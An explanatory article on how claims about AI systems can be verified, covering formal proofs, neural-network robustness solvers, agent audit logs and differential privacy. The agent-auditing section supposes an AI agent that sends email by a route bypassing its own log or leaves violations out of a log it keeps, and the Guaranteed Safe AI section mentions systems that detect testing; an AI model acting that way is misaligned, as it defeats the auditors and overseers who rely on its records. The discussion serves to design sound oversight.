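# Verifiable claims about AI systems: what can be proved, what needs social evidence, and who can check

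## What makes a claim about an AI system verifiable

A claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is verifiable if it is precise enough for someone to show it false, and if evidence and arguments can help determine whether it is true. Companies that build AI systems claim, for example, that a model withstands attack, that a translation service keeps documents private, or that a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. Customers, regulators and the people affected by these systems can rarely look inside the company to check these claims. Work on verifiable claims examines how to word a claim so that an outsider can check it, and what evidence the outsider would need.

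*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements" whose likelihood of being true can be assessed using evidence and arguments. By the time it was published, more than 80 AI organisations had issued ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether any of them kept to those principles. The report draws a comparison with air passengers, who trust the technologies, laws and institutions that surround an aircraft maker rather than its publicity about safety. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to earn trust in a comparable way, by making claims that others could hold them to.

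"Verification" has an older, stricter meaning in computer science, where formal verification seeks a mathematical proof that a technical statement is certainly true, given some assumptions. Brundage and colleagues use the word more loosely. Most of the claims that interest them will never be certain, but evidence can still show that they are likely or unlikely to be true. How much certainty is possible depends largely on the kind of property the claim is about.

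### Formal and socio-technical properties

A formal property is one stated mathematically, so a proof can establish or refute it for a given model under stated assumptions. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the goal as AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurance that they meet mathematically specified requirements. Someone writes the specification, the exact mathematical statement to prove. Engineers then design a system to meet it, and a person or program searches for a proof that it does.

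For decades, writing the proof took the most work. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose 8,700 lines of code needed about 165,000 lines of proof. Language models have changed this, and Donaldson dates the step change to late 2025. A model now writes the proof, and a separate, conventional program checks it. Since the checker rejects a faulty proof, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But no checker can catch a mistake in the specification. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which uses the proof language Lean on algorithms for machine-learning software, has the same limit. Lean checks the proof against the problem statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what practitioners mean by it.

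Some parts of an AI system are very well suited to proof. A language model computes its next token (a word or piece of a word) as a well-defined function of the text so far and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). One can therefore try to prove that a fast, heavily optimised program computes exactly that function, and Donaldson has begun a project to do so. But the quality of the model's answers depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands, as *AutoAssumption* concedes, so only benchmarks help in assessing it.

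*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists the conditions attached to even a sound proof: a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a correspondence between the formal object and the system in use. The correspondence is easy to forget. If a company proves something about one version of a model and then serves its customers another, the proof is still correct, but the customers can't conclude anything from it about the version they use.

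A socio-technical property belongs to a system together with the people, institutions and setting in which it works. Fairness is the usual example. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that attributing them to the technical tools inside those systems is a category error. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of safety, noting that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence for its 737 MAX-8 airliner. The airliner's version differed in key ways that nobody communicated to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

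The charge of a category error is a strong claim, and a reader need not accept all of it. The rate at which a tool recommends members of each group for a job is a useful fact about the tool, but whether the hiring is fair is a separate question. Kroll and colleagues argue more moderately that fairness benchmarks and robustness tests are necessary but do not on their own establish that a system is safe.

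### Four sample claims

Brundage and colleagues list claims that a developer might make, and four of them show how seldom a claim falls wholly on one side.

The claim "This system is robust even to adversarial examples" comes closest to a formal property. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a system fail. A specification of robustness describes an input and the changes an attacker may make to it, and requires that none of those changes alter the output. Whether a given model meets that specification is a mathematical question that a proof can settle. But the claim as worded specifies neither the inputs nor the changes, and real attackers can try something outside the specification. Testing and experience are needed to judge whether the specification covers the attacks the system will meet.

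A system has statistical parity when it gives a favourable decision to the same share of each demographic group. Anyone with a list of past decisions and each person's group can check this by counting, but the check covers only the system's own decisions, not those of the people who use it. Selbst and colleagues discuss tools that estimate a defendant's risk before trial and pass a recommendation to a judge. Suppose that such a tool recommends detention for 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. The judge follows every recommendation for one group, but in the other also detains another ten of every 100, whom the tool would have released. The tool still has parity, but the court detains 20 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. A guarantee about outcomes in court would need evidence about judges, who follow such recommendations inconsistently. A mathematical proof also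 cannot settle which definition of fairness to use when parity conflicts with another.

Security is even more mixed, because a developer who claims that "the cloud services on which our AI systems run are secure" is making several claims at once. It may be possible to prove that the software keeps each customer's data separate. Secure hardware can supply attestation, a signed report of which program it loaded. Both rest on assumptions about the hardware, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found ways to break some of these assumptions. Proofs don't cover the employees who hold the passwords or the suppliers who have access to the building, so someone has to inspect the company's practices. The claim also doesn't specify whom the service is secure against, and security against a careless employee requires very different evidence from security against a hostile intelligence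 agency.

The fourth claim is a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests". It has no formal part, and as worded it is arguably not verifiable, because it doesn't specify what would count as breaking it. The same list contains a narrower promise, to assess and report any harmful societal impacts of the developer's systems. An outsider can ask for those reports and compare them with harms known from other sources. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a tradeoff in this kind of rewording, since narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but the general ones tend to matter more to the public.

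### What a claim can be about, and what can support it

Claims also differ in what they are about. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) treats a verifiable claim as a statement, with a mechanism for verifying it, about an AI system or an artefact such as a model or a dataset. Brundage and colleagues also include claims about the organisation. A developer may therefore claim that a dataset contains no medical records, that a model trained on it resists a certain attack, that the deployed system waits for a person before it acts, or that the company publishes the harms it discovers.

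Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to the next. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) studies AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending email. Zhao treats "the deployed agent is the one we documented" as a claim that needs its own evidence. The identifiers of the model, its tools and its controls in the record of an actual run have to match those in force. Zhao notes that draft documentation guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work.

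Brundage and colleagues propose three kinds of mechanism to support claims about all these objects. Institutional mechanisms shape people's incentives and make their conduct visible. They include third-party audits, "red team" exercises in which people attack a system to find its flaws, rewards for outsiders who report bias or safety problems, and the sharing of information about incidents. Software mechanisms reveal how a particular system works or limit what it can leak. They include audit trails (logs of the steps in a system's development and operation), research into how models reach their outputs, and techniques that protect private data during training. Hardware mechanisms concern the physical machines. The report recommends security features for AI chips, precise accounts of how much computing power a project used, and public funding for academics' computing, since a university that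 cannot afford to run a large model cannot test its maker's claims about it. Brundage and colleagues expect these mechanisms to bring gradual improvement.

### What to fix before the checking begins

A mechanism produces evidence, but someone still has to decide what that evidence must contain for the claim to pass. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, accountants check whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable before accepting a job. Zhao adapts this practice to AI agents, defining a claim as auditable once someone has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a decision. The records must also be obtainable. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four.

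A record is only as trustworthy as the party that wrote it and the parties that could have changed it. An AI agent's own log and a mail server's log may describe the same email, but the mail server's log is better evidence because the agent can't edit it.

Under the decision rule, a claim that every action in scope met a policy can receive one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one authenticated action in scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records include every action in scope, and all of those actions complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

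"Undecidable" is a verdict because of a result in earlier work by the same group. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide from those records whether the agent complied. Logging more events of the same kind does not help. The proof is simple, as they say, but it means that leaving out one field when designing a log can make a whole class of policies uncheckable.

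### "A person approves every external email"

Zhao works through one claim in detail, using a teaching example with invented records and no actual agent run. In the example, a firm uses an agent that reads the documents in a folder, summarises them and emails them out. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". This claim doesn't specify a policy, period, record or writer, so the first step is to rewrite it.

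| To be fixed | Entry for the rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment that goes outside the firm must fall within a grant naming its recipient and attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before sending. |
| Actions and period | Everything the agent emailed outside the firm with an attachment during March 2026 |
| Records, and who writes each | The agent keeps its own log. The authorisation server, which issues permissions, logs the grants. The mail gateway, through which all external email has to go, logs the deliveries. |
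| Decision rule | The three verdicts above, with the gateway's log, if complete, as evidence that no email is missing |

A grant here is a signed permission that identifies the attachment by its hash, a short code that changes if the file does. The auditor then encounters the evidence in five states, which Zhao labels A to E.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but contains no record of any email, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim about March is true.

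State B brings in all three logs for one email, tx-19. The agent's log lists a grant. The authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user approved that grant for the same recipient and the same attachment, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later with a matching hash. This email met the policy, but the claim about March remains open until somebody has matched every other delivery in the same way.

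In state C, the auditor examines tx-23, an email that the gateway delivered to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation that a user gave in the chat window, but no grant. The authorisation server's log is complete for that period and contains no grant that covers the email. This one email is enough to contradict the March claim.

State D covers gaps in the records. For tx-31, the agent's log names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the email to other records, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Zhao argues that calling this a violation would be an error, because the lost log may have recorded a grant. The email is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

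In State E, the agent's log carries valid signatures, and each entry includes a hash of the one before, so tampering with an entry breaks the chain. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. No grant matches the fourth email, but unlike tx-23, it has no entry in the agent's log to tie it to the agent. The case stays undecidable until another record, such as an identifier for the program that sent the email, shows whether the agent sent it.

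### What the rewriting cost

The resulting claim is narrower than the firm's original sentence. It covers only one month and one version of one policy. It excludes emails without attachments, so it would still be true if an agent pasted a confidential document into the body of such an email. It also allows one approval to cover a batch of documents sent to one recipient, whereas a casual reader of "a person approves every external email" would probably imagine someone looking at each message.

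The rewritten claim is stricter in one respect, because it counts only a grant from the authorisation server as approval. Someone may well have looked at tx-23 and clicked "confirm" in the chat window, which would be approval in the everyday sense. Zhao has a good reason not to count the click, since the agent's own software recorded it. Under a draft internet standard for agents' identities, such confirmations likewise "do not by themselves constitute authorization". But the verdict "contradicted" applies to the rewritten claim and does not strictly refute the original sentence, just as a verdict of "supported" would not have established it. A firm that published either verdict beside the original sentence would mislead its customers.

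A grant is evidence that the account holder approved a recipient and a file, but even a perfect log can't show whether that person read the file or understood what they were agreeing to. That part of the claim remains socio-technical even after the rewriting.

### Three conditions for agents

Auditors have long tested whether records are complete and whether the right person approved a payment. Zhao argues that agents make these tests harder to pass because, by default, an agent writes the only record of its own actions and often of its own approvals too. Any claim that every action complied must therefore meet three conditions. The evidence must rule out unrecorded violations, which usually requires a second record that the agent does not write. It must also tie each approval to the details that matter, such as the recipient and the file. Finally, no one may treat a passed tamper check as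 proof that the log is complete.

The first condition can be proved by comparing two hypothetical months. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with valid grants, and logs them both. The second is identical except that the agent also sends a third email without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The logs are the same, so an auditor who reads only the log must return the same verdict for both months. "Contradicted" would be wrong for the first month and "supported" would be wrong for the second, so the auditor can avoid an error only by returning "undecidable". If a mail gateway had recorded the third email, the auditor could use its records to tell the two months apart.

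Signing the log doesn't solve this problem, because a signature covers only the entries that are there. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. Similarly, if only the agent records that a person approved an email, the records look the same whether or not anyone did.

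Refuting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting one. One email and a complete log of grants can be enough to refute a claim, but supporting it requires independent records that would have exposed any violation.

These results hold within a model that generously assumes that the independent writers record accurately and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent, and claims that the conditions are necessary but not that they are sufficient. In the email example, the firm's own identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. Those records are independent of the agent and the people who run it, but not of the firm, so a customer who distrusts the firm as a whole would need a record from someone outside it.

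## Claims that can be proved about how a model behaves

Researchers trying to prove claims about trained models have worked mostly on robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change a model's decision. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces this interest to Szegedy and colleagues, who pointed out that even the most accurate neural networks are not robust. Their main example was an image whose pixels had been changed in ways people could not see.

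A network's output is the result of arithmetic, so it is possible to state the claim exactly. A model is locally robust at an input x if no input within a distance ε of x changes its decision:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the decision and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Whoever makes the claim has to choose how to measure distance. For images, researchers often let every colour value change by up to ε independently of the others. With ε = 2/255, each value can move up to two steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

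Testing can refute such a claim by finding one bad input, but it can't establish the claim, because there are too many inputs to try. A proof has to cover all of them at once. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, consists of 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or change by one step up or down, the number of possible images has more than 1,400 digits.

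### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network's calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. It starts with the ranges of the inputs and calculates each layer's ranges from those of the layer before. For example, the lowest possible value of a − b is the lowest a minus the highest b. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Applying ReLU to both ends of a range gives the new range.

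An example network has two inputs, two intermediate values h1 and h2, and an output m. Its decision at x = (1, 0.5) holds as long as m is positive. The claim is that m stays positive when each input changes by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| x2 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |
| h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 |
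| h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 | 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7 |
| m = 2h1 + h2 − 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 1.4 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 1.6 |

Since m is at least 0.4 for every permitted input, the table is a complete proof of the claim.

If h1 and h2 stay the same but the last step becomes m = h1 − h2 + 0.3, the lower bound is 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1, so the proof fails even though the claim is true. The bound combines the lowest value of h1, which requires x1 = 0.9, with the highest value of h2, which requires x1 = 1.1, and no single input has both values of x1. Neither ReLU receives a negative number in this range, so the calculation simplifies to m = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.3 = 1.3 − 2x2. The lowest true value of m is therefore 0.1, at x2 = 0.6.

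In the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Albarghouthi writes that these methods "can make stupid mistakes" when their ranges are too loose, but that they work well in practice. Developers can train a network so that its interval bounds stay tight, which makes the later proof easier.

### Solvers that settle the question either way

Interval bounds are sound, meaning they never prove a false claim, but they leave some true claims unproved. A complete solver will eventually either prove the claim or find a counterexample. Most of the best solvers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases whenever the bounds are too loose.

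In the example, the solver could cut the range of x1 in half and compute interval bounds for each half. Both lower bounds are 0, which is still not positive. If it cuts each half in two again, the lower bound on all four pieces is 0.05, which proves the claim.

At ε = 0.2, splitting cannot prove the claim because the claim is false. The input (1, 0.7) is within the permitted distance and gives m = 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1. The network is robust at x for any ε below 0.15, but unsplit intervals prove this only for ε below 0.075.

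Solvers can also split on the ReLUs. Each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero, and once the solver fixes which case applies at every ReLU, the network becomes a linear formula that is easy to minimise. If the bounds leave k ReLUs unsettled, there may be up to 2ᵏ combinations. A good solver rules out many at once by computing tighter bounds, for instance by tracking how each value depends on the inputs, as in the hand simplification to 1.3 − 2x2.

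### Randomised smoothing

A complete solver needs the network's weights, and its running time can explode as the network grows. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by changing the model. To classify x, the smoothed model g makes many copies of x, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each copy, runs the original model f on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g's decision stays the same for every input within a Euclidean distance R of x, where

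R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is a lower bound on the probability that f gives the leading answer on a noisy copy, and pB is an upper bound on the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Setting pB to 1 − pA is always valid and shortens the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The formula comes from the worst case, a model whose two decisions meet at a flat boundary. If noise leaves the decision unchanged with probability pA, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x. An attacker who moves the input that far reaches the boundary, where the noisy copies split evenly between the two decisions. If the boundary has any other shape but pA is the same, the attacker has to move the input at least as far to get an even split.

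For a large model nobody can calculate pA exactly, so the certifier estimates it from samples. If σ is 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the certifier can be 99.9 per cent confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. The same result with 100,000 copies raises the radius only to about 1.9. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and large radii require many samples. Increasing σ also enlarges the radius for a given pA, but more noise makes the input harder to classify. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model g, so a company that certifies g and then serves f, which takes much less computation to run, has proved nothing about its service.

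### What the 2026 competition achieved

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition that tests solvers on a common set of problems. The organisers ran 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. Each task gave the tool a network, a specification and a time limit, and the tool had to prove the specification or produce a counterexample. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

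The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled about 94 per cent of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Many of the tasks are no longer hard. A simple tool entered as a baseline settled 1,551 of them. One set of 186 tasks concerns small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first attempted these tasks, some took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of under two minutes per task, and 47 of the claims are false.

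The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for it, which allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. The same tool proved only 123 of 200 tasks for two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, even though each colour value could change by just one step out of 255. The designers of those tasks had removed the images that a basic method could already verify. Parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the architecture, the permitted changes and how the tasks were chosen.

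Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result calls for caution because the designers had also removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof would seldom be caught. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tasks.

Language models are transformers too, but far larger. *AutoAssumption* includes tests on two language models with about eight billion parameters each. These are small by today's standards, but each is 58 times the size of VGGNet16 and more than 100,000 times the size of the vision transformers.

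Making a classifier provably robust also lowers its accuracy. One group of competition tasks used classifiers trained specifically so that solvers could certify them. On CIFAR-10, the one with the best certified results for changes of up to 2/255 classified 83.5 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66 per cent. For changes of up to 8/255, the best network's figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. The two vision transformers classified only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

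A certified accuracy of 66 per cent means that 66 per cent of the test images each have their own proof. A new photograph has no proof unless someone runs the solver on it. Whether the figure holds for new photographs is a statistical question, and the answer depends on the deployment distribution, which is the range of inputs the system receives in actual use and how often each occurs.

### What a proof rests on

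Every proof of this kind starts from a specification, and a good one is hard to write for language. A benchmark called safeNLP tests small filters that could screen what users ask a chatbot. One filter is for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and another is for medical questions that might draw harmful advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the filter, which has about 4,000 parameters, classifies the list. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and took the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The filter meets the specification if it gives the right answer at every point in the box.

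α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 specifications and refuted the other 662. The proofs are correct, but a rewording that the designers did not think of may fall outside the box. A counterexample, meanwhile, may be a list of numbers that corresponds to no sentence at all. And the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. A developer who announced that the filter "provably recognises the question however users phrase it" would be claiming much more than the solver had shown.

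Proving a claim about events outside the computer also requires a mathematical model of the world. The competition includes a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The researchers couldn't list every image a camera might take, so they used a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variations in the scene. Nine tools solved all 60 tasks. But their results hold only for images that the second network can generate, and someone has to check separately how well those match what a real camera sees in, say, fog.

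Finally, the proof has to be about the system that people actually use, and rounding alone can make that system differ from the one analysed. Many solvers reason about exact numbers, whereas computers round, and the result can vary slightly with the order in which a chip adds numbers. Near a decision boundary, this may change the answer. Under earlier competition rules, one tool could prove a specification while another "refuted" it within the permitted tolerance, and both counted as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but they concede that for borderline cases any definition of a valid counterexample depends on the software that runs the network. Some tools instead try to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers for testing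 such tools.

Solvers have bugs as well. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Users usually have to take a "proved" result on trust, because the tool doesn't supply a proof that a second program could check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

For the proof to apply to a deployed model, that model must also have the same weights as the one in the proof. Zero-knowledge proofs and attestation can provide evidence of which model ran, but neither improves the specification that the model was proved to meet.

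### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a research programme for proving claims about how a powerful AI system behaves in the world, not only about how it responds to altered pixels. They argue that testing can find failures but can't rule them out, especially if a system can tell when it is being tested. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

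One proposal for proving that an AI system is safe has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would describe roads, weather and other drivers. The car would monitor whether the model's assumptions still held and switch to a simpler backup controller if they didn't.

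People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is safer than relying on a prediction of what the person will do, but if the set is large enough to be realistic, a system may be able to prove that only a few useful actions are safe.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would lack accurate data about the starting conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about biology, where a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". For example, much of human RNA has no known function.

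Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection and offer three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is right, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability is only 37 per cent after 1,000 steps.

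They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong. The knowledge behind the plan might also be stored in weights that nobody can interpret, which would make it useless for an auditable proof.

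Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. That is a good reason to write world models down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantees will be strong.

Writing the specification is a separate problem, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but checking this would require extracting beliefs from a neural network. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary conditions but fail once a capable system optimises its behaviour to score well on it.

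They suggest several ways around this. Engineers can write cautious specifications that forbid more than necessary, or learn specifications from data about human preferences, although such data usually fit several incompatible specifications. They can also specify the whole system rather than its parts. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but it is much easier to state that the car must not hit anything. This last suggestion works well for physical harms that sensors can measure, but it offers little for a chatbot, whose harms happen later and out of sight.

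A proponent of provable safety, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepts most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions, expecting both more powerful adversaries and more mathematically capable AI within a decade. More capable AI would certainly help with the proofs, but it would help less with missing biological data, which somebody has to collect in a laboratory.

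The two sides are closer on narrow properties. Dalrymple and colleagues list some early targets, such as a computer that provably refuses a login without the right credentials. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank work on AI security, and formal verification of security properties came ninth for importance. Such verification aims to prevent specific actions, such as a system copying data out without authorisation. An engineer can define unauthorised copying in terms of files and network connections, without a theory of harm.

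### An argument that verification must be incomplete

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims to have found a limit on verification that no amount of computing power could overcome. Hasan encodes an input, an output and a policy as a string of bits x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A list of the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list will print it.

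Hasan's theorem is that every sound proof system has a threshold for n above which it can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". If it could prove one for some very large n, a short program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first proof of such a statement and print its x. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, so it is far shorter than n bits. This gives x a description shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

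Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a given complexity, but this does not follow. The proof doesn't use P, and without P the theorem is Chaitin's 1974 result that a formal system cannot prove that particular strings are very complex. A verifier only has to prove P(x), not that x is very complex.

The error shows up even with a trivial policy, under which an output complies if its first bit is 0. Half of all outputs comply, which fits Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and many of the compliant outputs are extremely complex. Yet a verifier can certify every one of them by checking the first bit. Hasan's remedy of attaching a proof to each output is also inconsistent with the argument. The paper already defines verification as the existence of a proof that a fixed checker accepts, so if the conclusion were true, the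 remedy would fail in the same cases.

No algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever take a given action. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, and can design programs with proof in mind. A fixed network that reads an input of fixed size, computes an output and stops is an even easier case in principle. A complete solver could determine whether the network is robust given enough time, but in practice this may take far too long.

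### When proofs become cheap

Proving things about ordinary code has quickly become easier. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) reported how often language models could write code together with a proof that it met a formal specification. As of September 2025, they succeeded 82 per cent of the time in the verification language Dafny but only 27 per cent of the time in Lean. By November 2026, *AutoAssumption* had used AI to write complete, Lean-checked proofs for 89 published algorithms.

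Of these, 26 are methods of speculative decoding, which saves time by having a small language model draft text and a large one check it. A customer might reasonably ask whether the faster service gives the same answers. For eight published methods, the proofs show that the output has exactly the same probability distribution as the output of the large model alone. Five of the eight had been published with this claim but without a proof. Such proofs require few resources to produce, so it is reasonable to expect one whenever a developer makes a claim like this.

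Lean still doesn't check the running code itself. One AI agent wrote a mathematical description of each program, a test checked that the description covered every line of logic, and a second agent translated the description into Lean. If the description misstates what a line does, Lean may accept a proof about a slightly different program.

This approach is harder to apply to trained networks. A proof can set out step by step why an algorithm works, but there may be no short explanation of why billions of learned numbers give a robust answer, only an enormous number of cases to check. AI can speed up writing the tools that check them. Researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding assistant Claude Code to build one such tool, Vibecheck, in two months, and it came second in the competition with no wrong answers. However, Vibecheck's verdicts are only as reliable as its code, whereas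 a proof in Lean can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it.

Another approach is to replace the network with code that can be proved correct. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a method that extracts the algorithm a trained network has learned, writes it as Python code, and proves in Dafny that the code is correct. The example is a network that adds numbers, and the proof covers all numbers, not just those in the training data. The proof applies only to the extracted code, so the developer has to run that code in place of the network. Nobody knows whether the method can extend from addition to anything like a conversation.

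The remaining work is deciding what to prove. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) lists "high modeling cost" as the weakness of formal verification, and a faster prover doesn't remove it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases in which two candidates disagree, so that people can see what they are choosing between. But people still have to choose, and when proofs are easy to produce, a developer can easily publish hundreds of correct theorems that don't answer the question its customers care about. For example, the proofs about speculative decoding show that if the large model gives dangerous medical advice once in every thousand answers, the faster version does so just as often.

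## Privacy guarantees and what they leave out

A company that trains a model on its customers' records may tell them that "your data is kept private". Part of that assurance can be proved. Developers can train a model with differential privacy, a mathematical property that limits how much anyone can learn from the inclusion of a single record. But customers usually expect more from privacy than this property covers.

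Simpler safeguards often fail. Dwork and Roth (2014) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that three film titles and rough viewing dates can be enough to identify a person. Netflix once published viewing records without names, and outsiders identified some subscribers by matching the records with public ones on the Internet Movie Database. Releasing only totals can fail too. If a medical database reveals how many patients have the sickle cell trait, and how many patients not named X have it, subtracting the second number from the first shows whether X has it.

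### The definition and a coin-flip example

Differential privacy requires some randomness in whatever the company releases. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output, such as a statistic or a trained model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

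Pr stands for probability. When δ is zero, adding or removing the record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. If ε and δ are both zero, the output can't depend on the data at all.

The easiest example is randomised response. Survey researchers began using it in the mid-twentieth century, according to *Randomized Response Surveys*, a guide from the open-source privacy project OpenDP. A researcher asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each person privately flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of the larger probability to the smaller is 3 for either response, so ε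 = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0.

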